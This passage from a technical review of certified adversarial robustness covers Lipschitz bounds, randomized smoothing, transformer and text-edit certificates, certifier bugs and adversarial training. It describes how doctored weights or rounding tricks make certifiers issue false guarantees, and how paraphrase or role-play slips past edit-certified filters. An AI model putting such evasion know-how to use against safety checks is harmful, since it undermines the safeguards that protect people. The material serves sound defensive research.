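2. For a given share p, the average is largest if f votes for the class exactly where the component is highest. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the normal curve.
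3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).
4. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(s(x)) is at most the product of these quantities, which is 1/σ.

At p = 0.9, for example, φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) is 0.175 and the slope of Φ⁻¹ is 5.70, and their product is 1.

The usual margin argument then gives the radius, with Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) as the two highest scores and M as the difference between them. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L = 1/σ, so the certified radius is M/(2L). In the example, M is 2.56 and L is 2, so the radius is again 0.64.

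Transforming the vote shares by Φ⁻¹ makes a large difference to the certified radius. Salman and colleagues also prove that the raw vote shares have a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, that constant would certify a radius of only 0.25. Step 2 implies a constant half as large, which still certifies only 0.50. Vote shares change slowly when they are close to 0 or 1, but a single constant for the raw shares must also hold where they change fastest.

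Smoothing therefore gets its Lipschitz constant from the noise rather than from the weights, as a Lipschitz-constrained network does. The base network can have any architecture and any Lipschitz constant of its own. The drawback is that the program can only estimate the smooth scores by sampling.

### How the methods compare

Brau and colleagues point out that verification only checks a network, whereas smoothing and Lipschitz constraints also make it more robust. The table lists the norms researchers most often use with each method.

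| Method | Type of guarantee | Cost per certified prediction | Usual norm | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Certain, but may return "unknown" | About two forward passes | Maximum | Needed in practice to make the bounds tight |
| Linear relaxations | Certain, with fewer "unknown" results | More than interval bounds, rising with network size | Maximum, sometimes Euclidean | Not required, but usually needed for good results |
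| Exact verification | Certain, and settles every case given enough time | From seconds to hours, exponential in the worst case | Maximum | Not required, but makes the search much faster |
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% | About 100,000 forward passes | Euclidean | Training on noisy images, or a denoiser in front of an existing classifier |
| Lipschitz-constrained networks | Certain, but the radius may be too small | One forward pass | Euclidean | Needed, usually with special layers |

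## Attention, text and image segmentation

Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average over all the tokens:

1. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value.
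2. The scaled dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for the pair.
3. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer averages the values using these weights.

Attention weights depend on the input, so multiplying the matrices' spectral norms does not bound how much the output can change. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm.

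### A two-token example

Let the input be two tokens, each a single number, s and t. Suppose the queries, keys and values all equal the numbers themselves. The first token's score is s² with itself and st with the second token, so its output is

(s e^(s²) + t e^(st)) / (e^(s²) + e^(st)).

At s = 0, both scores are zero and the output is the plain average, t/2. Raising s slightly moves weight towards the second token, and it does so faster the larger t is. The slope at s = 0 is

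½ + t²/4.

With t = 10, the slope is 25.5, and raising s from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 5 to 7.3. With t = 100, the slope is about 2,500, and raising s from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 50 to 73. Since t has no upper limit, no single Lipschitz constant holds for every input.

Attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within fixed limits, as pixel values do. The constant depends on those limits, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the known bounds on it grow with both the size of the input and the number of tokens. In a deep network, the limits for each layer also depend on the weights of all the layers before it.

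### Lipschitz substitutes and what they cost

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example, the first token then has weights proportional to 1 for itself and e^(−(s−t)²) for the second token. The slope with respect to s is at most about 1.3 for every t, because the weight of a distant token falls much faster than its distance grows.

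This version is Lipschitz only if queries and keys share a weight matrix, which makes the layer less flexible. The bound also grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as log N in the maximum norm and √N log N in the Euclidean norm. For 1,000 tokens, one 64-dimensional attention head and weight matrices with a spectral norm of 1, the Euclidean bound is about 74 per layer.

Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character of English text, with attention scores based on either dot products or distances. With six layers, the test loss was 1.021 for dot products and 1.023 for distances. It rose to 1.103 when they also divided each distance-based attention layer by its maximum-norm bound to enforce a small Lipschitz constant. Using 16 layers removed most of this increase, lowering the loss to 1.029.

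*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses cosine similarity instead. It divides each query, key and value vector v by √(‖v‖² + ε). Here ε is a small smoothing constant. Every vector then has a length below 1, so large inputs cannot produce large scores. But the layer loses most of the information in the vectors' lengths, and the bound on its Euclidean Lipschitz constant grows with 1/√ε and with the square of the number of tokens. For 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, with all other factors equal to 1, the bound is about 200,000.

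Layer normalization, another standard part of a transformer, causes a similar problem. It subtracts the average from a vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation. This turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), which multiplies the distance between them by 1,000. Adding a small constant to the denominator makes the Lipschitz constant finite but still large. LipsFormer's CenterNorm replaces the division with multiplication by D/(D − 1), where D is the number of entries, so its Lipschitz constant is close to 1 when D is large. But CenterNorm does not keep the vectors at a standard size, so other parts of the network have to stop them from growing.

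One LipsFormer model reached 82.7 per cent clean accuracy on ImageNet and trained without the usual gradual increase in learning rate. However, Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer for stable training and control its Lipschitz bound only at the start of training, so the bound can grow if the weights grow later.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, enforced a Lipschitz bound throughout training. They removed layer normalization, limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, and divided the attention scores by the dimension d of the query and key vectors instead of the usual √d. With this scaling, attention is 1-Lipschitz as long as the root mean square of each token's entries is at most 1. As in some other 1-Lipschitz residual designs, they replaced each residual sum with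 a weighted average, in which the weight of the block's output is one divided by the number of layers.

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare, predicted the next token with 60 per cent accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a public baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

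The results were much worse for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The table gives each network's next-token accuracy and its largest activation during a test.

| Network | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
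| Enforced bound | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Enforced bound | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Enforced bound | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last network matched the ordinary transformer only after training on four times as much text. Its bound is large because the layers' bounds multiply. A feed-forward block with two matrices at the limit of 16 has a bound of about 227, after a correction for its activation function. With α = 1/12, each such block multiplies the network's bound by about 20. Attention blocks multiply it further, by factors that grow with the size of their inputs. The small internal values suggest that the network operates far from this worst case, but a certificate has to use the proven bound.

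A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification. Even a margin of 10 would give a certified radius below 10⁻²⁶³, far smaller than the gap of about 10⁻¹⁶ between neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

The bound of 10 could certify predictions against very small changes to the token vectors, but an attacker who edits a prompt replaces whole tokens. In this network, each token's initial vector has an RMS of at most 1, so replacing a token can move its vector by up to 2 and the scores by up to 20. To guarantee the same prediction, the highest score would have to exceed the next by at least 40, which means odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 between the two most likely tokens. The network's average loss of 5.05 corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per cent for the correct token. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified radii for their transformers.

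Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Theoretical work continues in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026). Some image models keep a transformer's general layout but drop attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces attention with a parameter-free, 1-Lipschitz shift operation, and LipNeXt also uses shifts.

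### Counting edits in text

Text needs a different threat model because characters are discrete and an attacker can change the length of the input. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. For example, "good" and "food" are one edit apart. In one collection of news items, a single edit can produce up to 85,686 variants of one text.

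In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant for the Levenshtein distance. Their networks turn each character into a vector, apply convolutions and ReLUs, sum the vectors over all positions, and compute class scores with a linear layer.

The inner layers contain sequences of vectors, to which the Levenshtein distance does not apply. For these layers, they use the ERP distance, which lines up two sequences in their original order and may leave gaps in either. Each matched pair costs the norm of the difference between its two vectors, and each unmatched vector costs its own norm. The distance is the lowest possible total. This gives a constant for every part of the network:

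1. **Character vectors.** Inserting or deleting a character costs the norm of its vector, and replacing one costs the distance between two vectors. The constant is the largest of all these costs.
2. **Convolutions.** A kernel that covers q characters has one matrix for each position, and one changed character can affect q outputs. The constant is the sum of the q matrices' norms.
3. **ReLU and the sum over positions.** Neither increases the distance, so the constant is 1.
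4. **Final scores.** The constant for the lead of one class over another depends on the difference between their weight rows.

The product G of these constants limits how much one edit can reduce the lead. Dividing the lead over each rival by G and rounding down gives a number of edits, and the smallest such number is the certified radius. If G = 1 and the lead is 2.7, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.7, while three could reverse it. During training, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1.

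For each data set, the table shows results for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The attack is Charmer, which searches for damaging character edits.

| Task | Clean accuracy | One edit: under attack | One edit: certified | Two edits: under attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Sentiment of short sentences (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
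| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-news detection | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

When only one edit is allowed, a program can test every variant of a text. On the news topics, this exhaustive test confirmed 62.1 per cent of the texts as robust, and the Lipschitz certificate failed to certify more than a third of these robust texts. But the exhaustive test took 29 seconds per text, while the certificate took about 0.01 seconds.

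The fake-news figures in the table come from only 50 articles. On 1,000 articles, the method certified 88.9 per cent at one edit, 24.1 per cent at five and 4.3 per cent at ten. Longer texts were generally easier to certify, probably because a single character matters less in them.

The constraint reduced clean accuracy on the short sentences from 86 to 89 per cent to between 63 and 67 per cent, while always giving the same answer would score 55.7 per cent. All these networks had a single convolutional layer, and adding more layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

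Randomized smoothing offers another route to edit certificates. *RS-Del* (2023) takes a vote over copies of the text from which it has deleted characters or other units at random. If the deletions happen to remove every edited unit, the edits cannot affect the vote. With a deletion probability p and a vote share μ for the winning class, the share after r edits is at least

μ − 1 + pʳ.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this stays above one half for up to five edits. As with Gaussian smoothing, the base classifier can be a transformer, but the guarantee is probabilistic and requires many forward passes. *CERT-ED* (2024) also uses smoothing to certify text classifiers against edits.

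### What edit certificates cover for language models

Abad Rocamora and colleagues state that their method does not cover transformers. They cite the missing Lipschitz constant of attention and the tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens before the text reaches the network. Changing one character can alter how a word splits into tokens, and no one has a Lipschitz constant for that step. Removing the tokenizer is not an easy fix, because transformers tend to perform poorly when they take single characters as input.

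A certificate for a large language model would also need a different definition of success. The certificates above guarantee that one label stays the same, but a language model produces a long answer, and many different wordings of that answer may be equally acceptable or equally harmful. Guaranteeing that the answer stays the same would also not make it safe if the model's answer to the original prompt is already harmful.

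The larger problem is that edit distance measures meaning poorly. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Which steps open a door without its key?" are requests for much the same information, but they are at least 19 edits apart because the second is 19 characters longer. A filter certified to block everything within ten edits of the first question could still let the second through. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one letter, so a classifier certified at one edit on either sentence must give both the same label, even if the task is to tell them apart.

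Edit certificates can therefore protect a text classifier, such as a spam filter, against a few typing errors or deliberate misspellings, but they do not protect a language model against paraphrases, role-play or a harmful request spread over several messages.

Li, in *Certified Trustworthiness in the era of Large Language Models*, proposes a broader goal in which the attitude of a model's response must stay the same when an attacker adds, removes or changes up to a set percentage of the tokens in a detailed prompt. Longer prompts would allow more edits, and the wording of the response could change. No certificate exists for this goal so far, and Li says researchers still need to test whether this kind of robustness carries over to other aspects of trustworthiness.

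### Certifying every pixel of a segmented image

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to each pixel of an image. It suits existing Lipschitz methods better than text does, because the input is an image and convolutional networks perform well on the task. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network.

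Each pixel has its own class scores, so the usual formula gives it a certified radius of M/(L√2), where M is the margin at that pixel. A perturbation of the whole image with norm below this radius cannot change that pixel's label.

The network's Lipschitz bound also limits how many pixels' predicted labels one attack can change. The scores of all the pixels form one vector, which an attack of size ε can move by at most Lε, so the attacker has to divide this movement among the pixels. In the Euclidean norm, an attack can change a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii sum to at most ε². To find the worst case, a program sorts the pixels from smallest radius to largest and counts how many fit within this limit.

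If four correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, and ε is 0.1, individual certificates protect none of them, because each radius is below ε. The squares of the first three radii add up to 0.0083, which is within the limit of ε² = 0.01, but adding the fourth gives 0.0164. An attack can therefore change at most three of the four pixels, so the certified pixel accuracy is 25 per cent, although the guarantee does not identify which pixels stay correct.

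Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify, which applies randomized smoothing to an ordinary segmentation network. They used 1,024 × 1,024-pixel street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

| Epsilon | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Forward passes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 81.8% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 53.5% | 60 | 59.8 s |
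| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.3% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 38.9% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 120 | 63.3 s |

With enough samples, smoothing certified 1.3 percentage points more pixels at the smaller epsilon and 7.5 more at the larger, but it took about 600 times as long. Much of that time goes into statistical tests for each pixel, so doubling the number of forward passes hardly changes it. Smoothing's guarantee also has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, and its results come from only 100 images.

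These radii are very small for such large images. A Euclidean epsilon of 0.1 allows one colour value to change by about 25 brightness steps, or every value to change at once by about 0.014 of a step.

The guarantees can be weak on harder tasks. Massena and colleagues trained a network to mark polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in images from inside the bowel. At an epsilon of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss no more than 61 per cent of the polyp pixels, including those it misses without an attack. At 0.3, the limit rose to 87 per cent. The network took about 0.05 seconds per image, fast enough for use during an examination, but these guarantees are too weak for a doctor to rely on.

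## When a certificate is wrong or covers too little

A certificate can fail to protect a network because it is wrong or because it covers too little. A faulty program may certify a radius within which the prediction can change, which makes the certifier unsound. A correct certificate may still leave out the input change that causes harm, or guarantee a prediction that was already wrong.

Leino and colleagues proved that GloRo's certificates hold if the program has a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constants. The power method, which many certifiers use to compute the layers' spectral norms, gives a lower bound instead.

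### Bounding a spectral norm from above

The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector v by MᵀM and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which the matrix M stretches v. The spectral norm is the largest such factor, so until v points exactly in the direction M stretches most, the estimate is too low and the certified radius computed from it is too large.

Suppose a classifier gives two classes the scores 2x₁ and x₂. Its matrix multiplies x₁ by 2 and x₂ by 1, so its spectral norm is 2. At an input with a margin of 0.7, the decision boundary is 0.7/√5 = 0.313 away, and the correct certificate based on the spectral norm is 0.7/(2√2) = 0.247.

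Gram iteration avoids the error by working on the matrix instead of a vector. Each step replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After n steps, the program computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then takes the square root n times to undo the squaring. In the example, one step gives singular values of 4 and 1, a Frobenius norm of √17 = 4.123 and a bound of 2.031. The table compares the two methods, with the power method starting from the vector (0.1, 1).

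| Steps | Power method: norm | Power method: radius | Gram iteration: norm | Gram iteration: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 0.488 | 2.236 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 0.416 | 2.031 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 1.777 | 0.279 | 2.001 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 0.250 | 2.000 | 0.247 |

The power method's first two radii are false because they reach past the boundary at 0.313. The next two are true, but the Lipschitz argument doesn't prove them. With the starting vector (0, 1), the method would return 1 at every iteration. Errors also compound with depth, so a program that underestimates the norm of each of 20 layers by 1 per cent overstates the radius by 22 per cent.

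*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proved that Gram iteration gives an upper bound at every step. In the paper's test, it converged to within numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while the power method had not converged after 2,000. However, each step takes more computation because it multiplies matrices together, while the power method only multiplies a matrix by a vector. The program also rescales the matrix at each step to prevent overflow, and must undo the rescaling at the end to keep the bound valid.

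### A formally verified certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used Gram iteration in a certifier for GloRo-style networks. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The proof assumes a few standard facts, such as the inequality between the spectral and Frobenius norms.

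The certifier calculates with exact fractions. To keep these from growing too long, it cuts off the matrix entries after 16 decimal places at each step and adds a bound on the resulting error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which approaches the answer from above. For example, its estimates of √2 start at 2 and fall to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422.

This rigour barely lowers certified accuracy. On MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74 per cent of test images, compared with 95.76 per cent for GloRo's own program on the same network. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, the difference was 0.30 percentage points. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, but this happens only once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds.

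Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the GloRo program:

- **Faulty rescaling.** The power method divides its vector by its length at each step. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length. In a layer with very small weights, the length can be less than 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated norm comes out too low.
- **Tied scores.** When computing the score of the "not certified" class, the program should have left out only the winning class. It left out every class that tied with the winner. An input with equal scores for all classes lies exactly on the decision boundary, but the program certified it at every radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.
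- **Rounding to zero.** For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest size that ordinary 32-bit numbers can represent at full precision, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0. It then certified every output at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the faulty rescaling with an MNIST network that had 98.45 per cent accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network still computed essentially the same function, but the estimated norm of the second-to-last layer became far too small. GloRo's program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at a radius of 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,682 were certified by the program but had adversarial examples within that radius.

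This result came from a programming error that more iterations of the power method would not have fixed, though it is sometimes cited alongside that method's tendency to underestimate. The small differences in certified accuracy suggest that underestimation matters little in networks nobody has tampered with. The danger is greater for someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on its certificates. Tobler and colleagues conclude that the GloRo program is good enough for training, but security-critical systems need a verified certifier.

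### Rounding in the network itself

The verified certifier still assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the results of almost every operation are rounded. Rounding can make the scores for two inputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the deployed network is not a Lipschitz function.

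*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the slack in Lipschitz certificates is not always large enough to absorb these errors. For each of the three networks from the earlier study, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs that refute a certificate, all at tiny radii, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual test radii, a search around every certified test image found no false certificate.

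Murray then gave the attacker control of the weights. He added a bias of 1,000,000 to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and changed the output layer's biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this would barely change the scores. But 32-bit numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.03 rounds to 1,000,000, and subtracting 1,000,000 leaves 0 instead of 0.03. Biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier cannot detect the change.

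The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33 per cent, and the certifier certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9 per cent of the certified images. A more thorough search might find more false certificates.

His solution is to require a larger lead. Let K be a Lipschitz constant for the lead of the predicted class over a rival:

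1. Rounding may make the computed lead at the input x too large by at most E₁.
2. Moving from x to another input within ε can reduce the exact lead by at most Kε.
3. Rounding may make the computed lead at the other input too small by at most E₂.

The prediction is therefore safe if the computed lead is greater than Kε + E₁ + E₂ for every rival. The program bounds the errors layer by layer, multiplying the error from earlier layers by roughly the current layer's spectral norm and then adding the new rounding error. It also checks that no number can overflow. If the owner can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic, measurements from that run tighten the bounds. The table gives certified accuracy for networks run in 32-bit arithmetic.

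| Data and radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounds tightened by 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It also rejects many others on CIFAR-10 because the error bounds grow with the length of the input, which averages 207 times the certified radius there. A network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters, had a ratio of 35 and lost only about one percentage point of its certificates.

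Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven bound on its rounding error. This reduced the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from many hours to 20 seconds. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the program is ordinary Python code, so it could still contain bugs of the kind found in GloRo.

### Low-precision training in LipNeXt

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which has only 8 significant bits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

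For example, suppose a 2×2 rotation matrix has entries 0.6 and 0.8, up to sign. Bfloat16 rounds these to 0.6016 and 0.8008, so the stored matrix stretches every vector by a factor of about 1.0016. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks applies 96 orthogonal matrices, three per block. If each stretched vectors by this factor, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.16, and a certificate that assumes a constant of 1 could overstate the radius by 16 per cent.

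LipNeXt makes its matrices orthogonal again after each epoch, but Hu and colleagues don't report how close the final matrices are to orthogonal or which number format they used for certification. Errors made during training don't necessarily invalidate a certificate, because they affect it only through the final weights, and a program can compute upper bounds on the norms of those weights.

Rounding errors made while the network runs are harder to deal with. Murray's check certified nothing in float16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits. He did not test bfloat16, but the check rejects any network in which the number of inputs to a layer times the relative rounding error is at least 1. For a LipNeXt with 4,096 channels, this product would be 16 in bfloat16, compared with about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic. Some processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, which reduces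 the error. Murray leaves the analysis of such hardware to future work.

### Changes outside the norm ball

A correct certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. Many changes that leave an image's meaning intact are very large in the Euclidean norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, where the largest usual test radius is 108/255, or 0.424, simple arithmetic gives these sizes:

- **Lighting.** Brightening every colour value by two of the 255 steps, which is hardly visible, has a length of 2√3,072/255 = 0.435.
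- **Patches.** A sticker that covers 3 × 3 pixels and changes each of their 27 colour values by 0.5 has a length of 2.6.
- **Shifts and rotations.** If the left half of an image is black and the right half white, moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes a column of 32 pixels from one extreme to the other. With three values per pixel, the length is √96 = 9.8. A rotation by 4 degrees moves the outer parts of the image about as far.

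All of these fall outside the largest radius, the last by a factor of 23. The network may still classify such images correctly, but the certificate doesn't cover them, so only separate tests can show whether it does. High certified accuracy is therefore not evidence of robustness to rotation or stickers.

One remedy is to certify against a different set of changes. Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz argument does not depend on images or on a particular norm, and the edit certificates for text apply it to another distance. Each new set of changes still requires a suitable distance and a network with a known Lipschitz constant for that distance.

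### Wrong answers with valid certificates

A wrong prediction can also be certified. Murray reports both the share of test inputs that are certified and the share that are certified and correct, so the difference is the share with a certified wrong answer. These figures do not account for rounding. EMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and HIGGS is a two-class task from particle physics.

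| Data | Wrong answers | Certified wrong answers | Share of wrong answers with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.6% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.9% | 4.1% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.3% | 10.2% | 24% |
| EMNIST | 16.9% | 10.8% | 64% |
| HIGGS | 28.1% | 20.2% | 72% |

On the HIGGS dataset, nearly three quarters of the wrong predictions have a certificate, so a user who treated certified predictions as correct would often be misled. According to Brau and colleagues, no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

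The certified region may also contain inputs that need a different answer. Suppose a greyscale medical scan shows a small growth that covers four pixels and is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. Removing it changes the image by √4 × 0.2 = 0.4. A classifier with a certified radius of 0.424 on this scan must give the same diagnosis with and without the growth, so one of the two diagnoses is wrong. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better, and the right radius depends on the size of the smallest meaningful difference.

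### Why a narrow guarantee can still be useful

The main argument for certificates is that they cover every image in a region, and even a small region contains far too many images to test. Within a Euclidean radius of 36/255, an attacker can change 1,296 colour values by one brightness step each. Even if the attacker always changes the same 1,296 values and only chooses whether each goes up or down, there are 2^1296, or about 10³⁹⁰, possible images.

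A certificate is also precise enough to check, which makes a false one much easier to refute than a general claim that a network is "robust". Anyone with the weights can recompute the bound, and a single image within the radius that gets a different prediction proves the certificate false. Tobler et al. and Murray demonstrated the errors in existing certifiers this way.

The guarantee is most useful when the real disturbance has a known limit. If a machine classifies ten sensor readings, each accurate to within 0.01, the total measurement error has a Euclidean length of at most √10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.032. A sound certificate with a radius of 0.05 guarantees that this error cannot change the prediction. An attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign has no such limit, and a Euclidean certificate of the usual size offers little protection.

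## Certified accuracy compared with accuracy under attack

Most of the networks that best resist attacks have no certificate. Their developers use adversarial training, which attacks the network while it learns, and then attack the finished network to measure its robustness. The resulting accuracy is usually much higher than certified accuracy for the same threat model, but it covers only the attacks the evaluators tried.

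### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation. The attacker controls the inner maximum and the trainer controls the outer minimum.

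Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a common version for CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm epsilon of 8/255:

1. The program adds a random permitted perturbation to each image.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
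3. It cuts any total change larger than 8/255 back to 8/255.
4. It carries out steps 2 and 3 ten times.
5. It updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, with an extra term that protects clean accuracy.

Steps 1 to 4 are called projected gradient descent (PGD). They make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

Brau and colleagues point out that PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. If the true worst-case loss on an image is 1.0, PGD might find a perturbation with a loss of 0.8. Training with interval bounds instead minimises an upper bound, which might be 1.5 for the same image, and only an upper bound can support a certificate.

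### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is the standard test for adversarially trained networks. It combines four attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **APGD with a ratio loss** uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant.
- **FAB** searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary.
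- **Square** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses the resulting accuracy.

Simpler attacks can come close to this result. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack usually gives an accuracy only about one percentage point higher. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested the top models on RobustBench with BETA, an attack derived from a different formulation of adversarial training. With 30 steps and no restarts, BETA gave almost the same accuracies as AutoAttack, which uses many more steps. This agreement makes it less likely that the attacks overlook a large weakness, but a future attack could still exploit one they all miss.

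### Gradient masking and broken defences

Many earlier defences looked robust only because the attacks failed for technical reasons. Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides useful gradients from attacks without removing the adversarial examples. It can happen in several ways:

- **Rounding.** Suppose a defence rounds each input value to the nearest tenth. A value of 0.44 becomes 0.4, and a very small change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. But raising the value to 0.46 changes the rounded value to 0.5, which may change the prediction. An attacker can get around the defence by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.
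- **Very large scores.** If the correct class leads by 120, softmax gives its rival a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for a 32-bit number. The computed gradient of cross-entropy is then exactly zero. Dividing the scores by 100 restores the gradient without moving the decision boundary, and AutoAttack's ratio loss avoids the problem altogether.
- **Randomness.** If a network adds fresh noise on every run, a perturbation that works for one draw of the noise may fail for the next. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

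Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* that averaging attacks have often defeated randomised defences, and that stronger, tailored attacks quickly broke defences that adapt the network or the input at test time. The ten detection methods and thirteen defences on NIST's list also failed against attacks designed for them. Brau and colleagues describe such failures as common among input transformations, denoisers and detectors.

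If an attack without access to the weights succeeds more often than one with access, this suggests that the gradients are misleading, because more information should never make an attacker weaker. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, checks for a discrepancy between the two kinds of attack before the main evaluation, with a threshold of 0.15. Passing such a check does not rule out gradient masking.

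### How far adversarial training has scaled

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on 233 combinations of model size and data set to find out how robustness grows with scale. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

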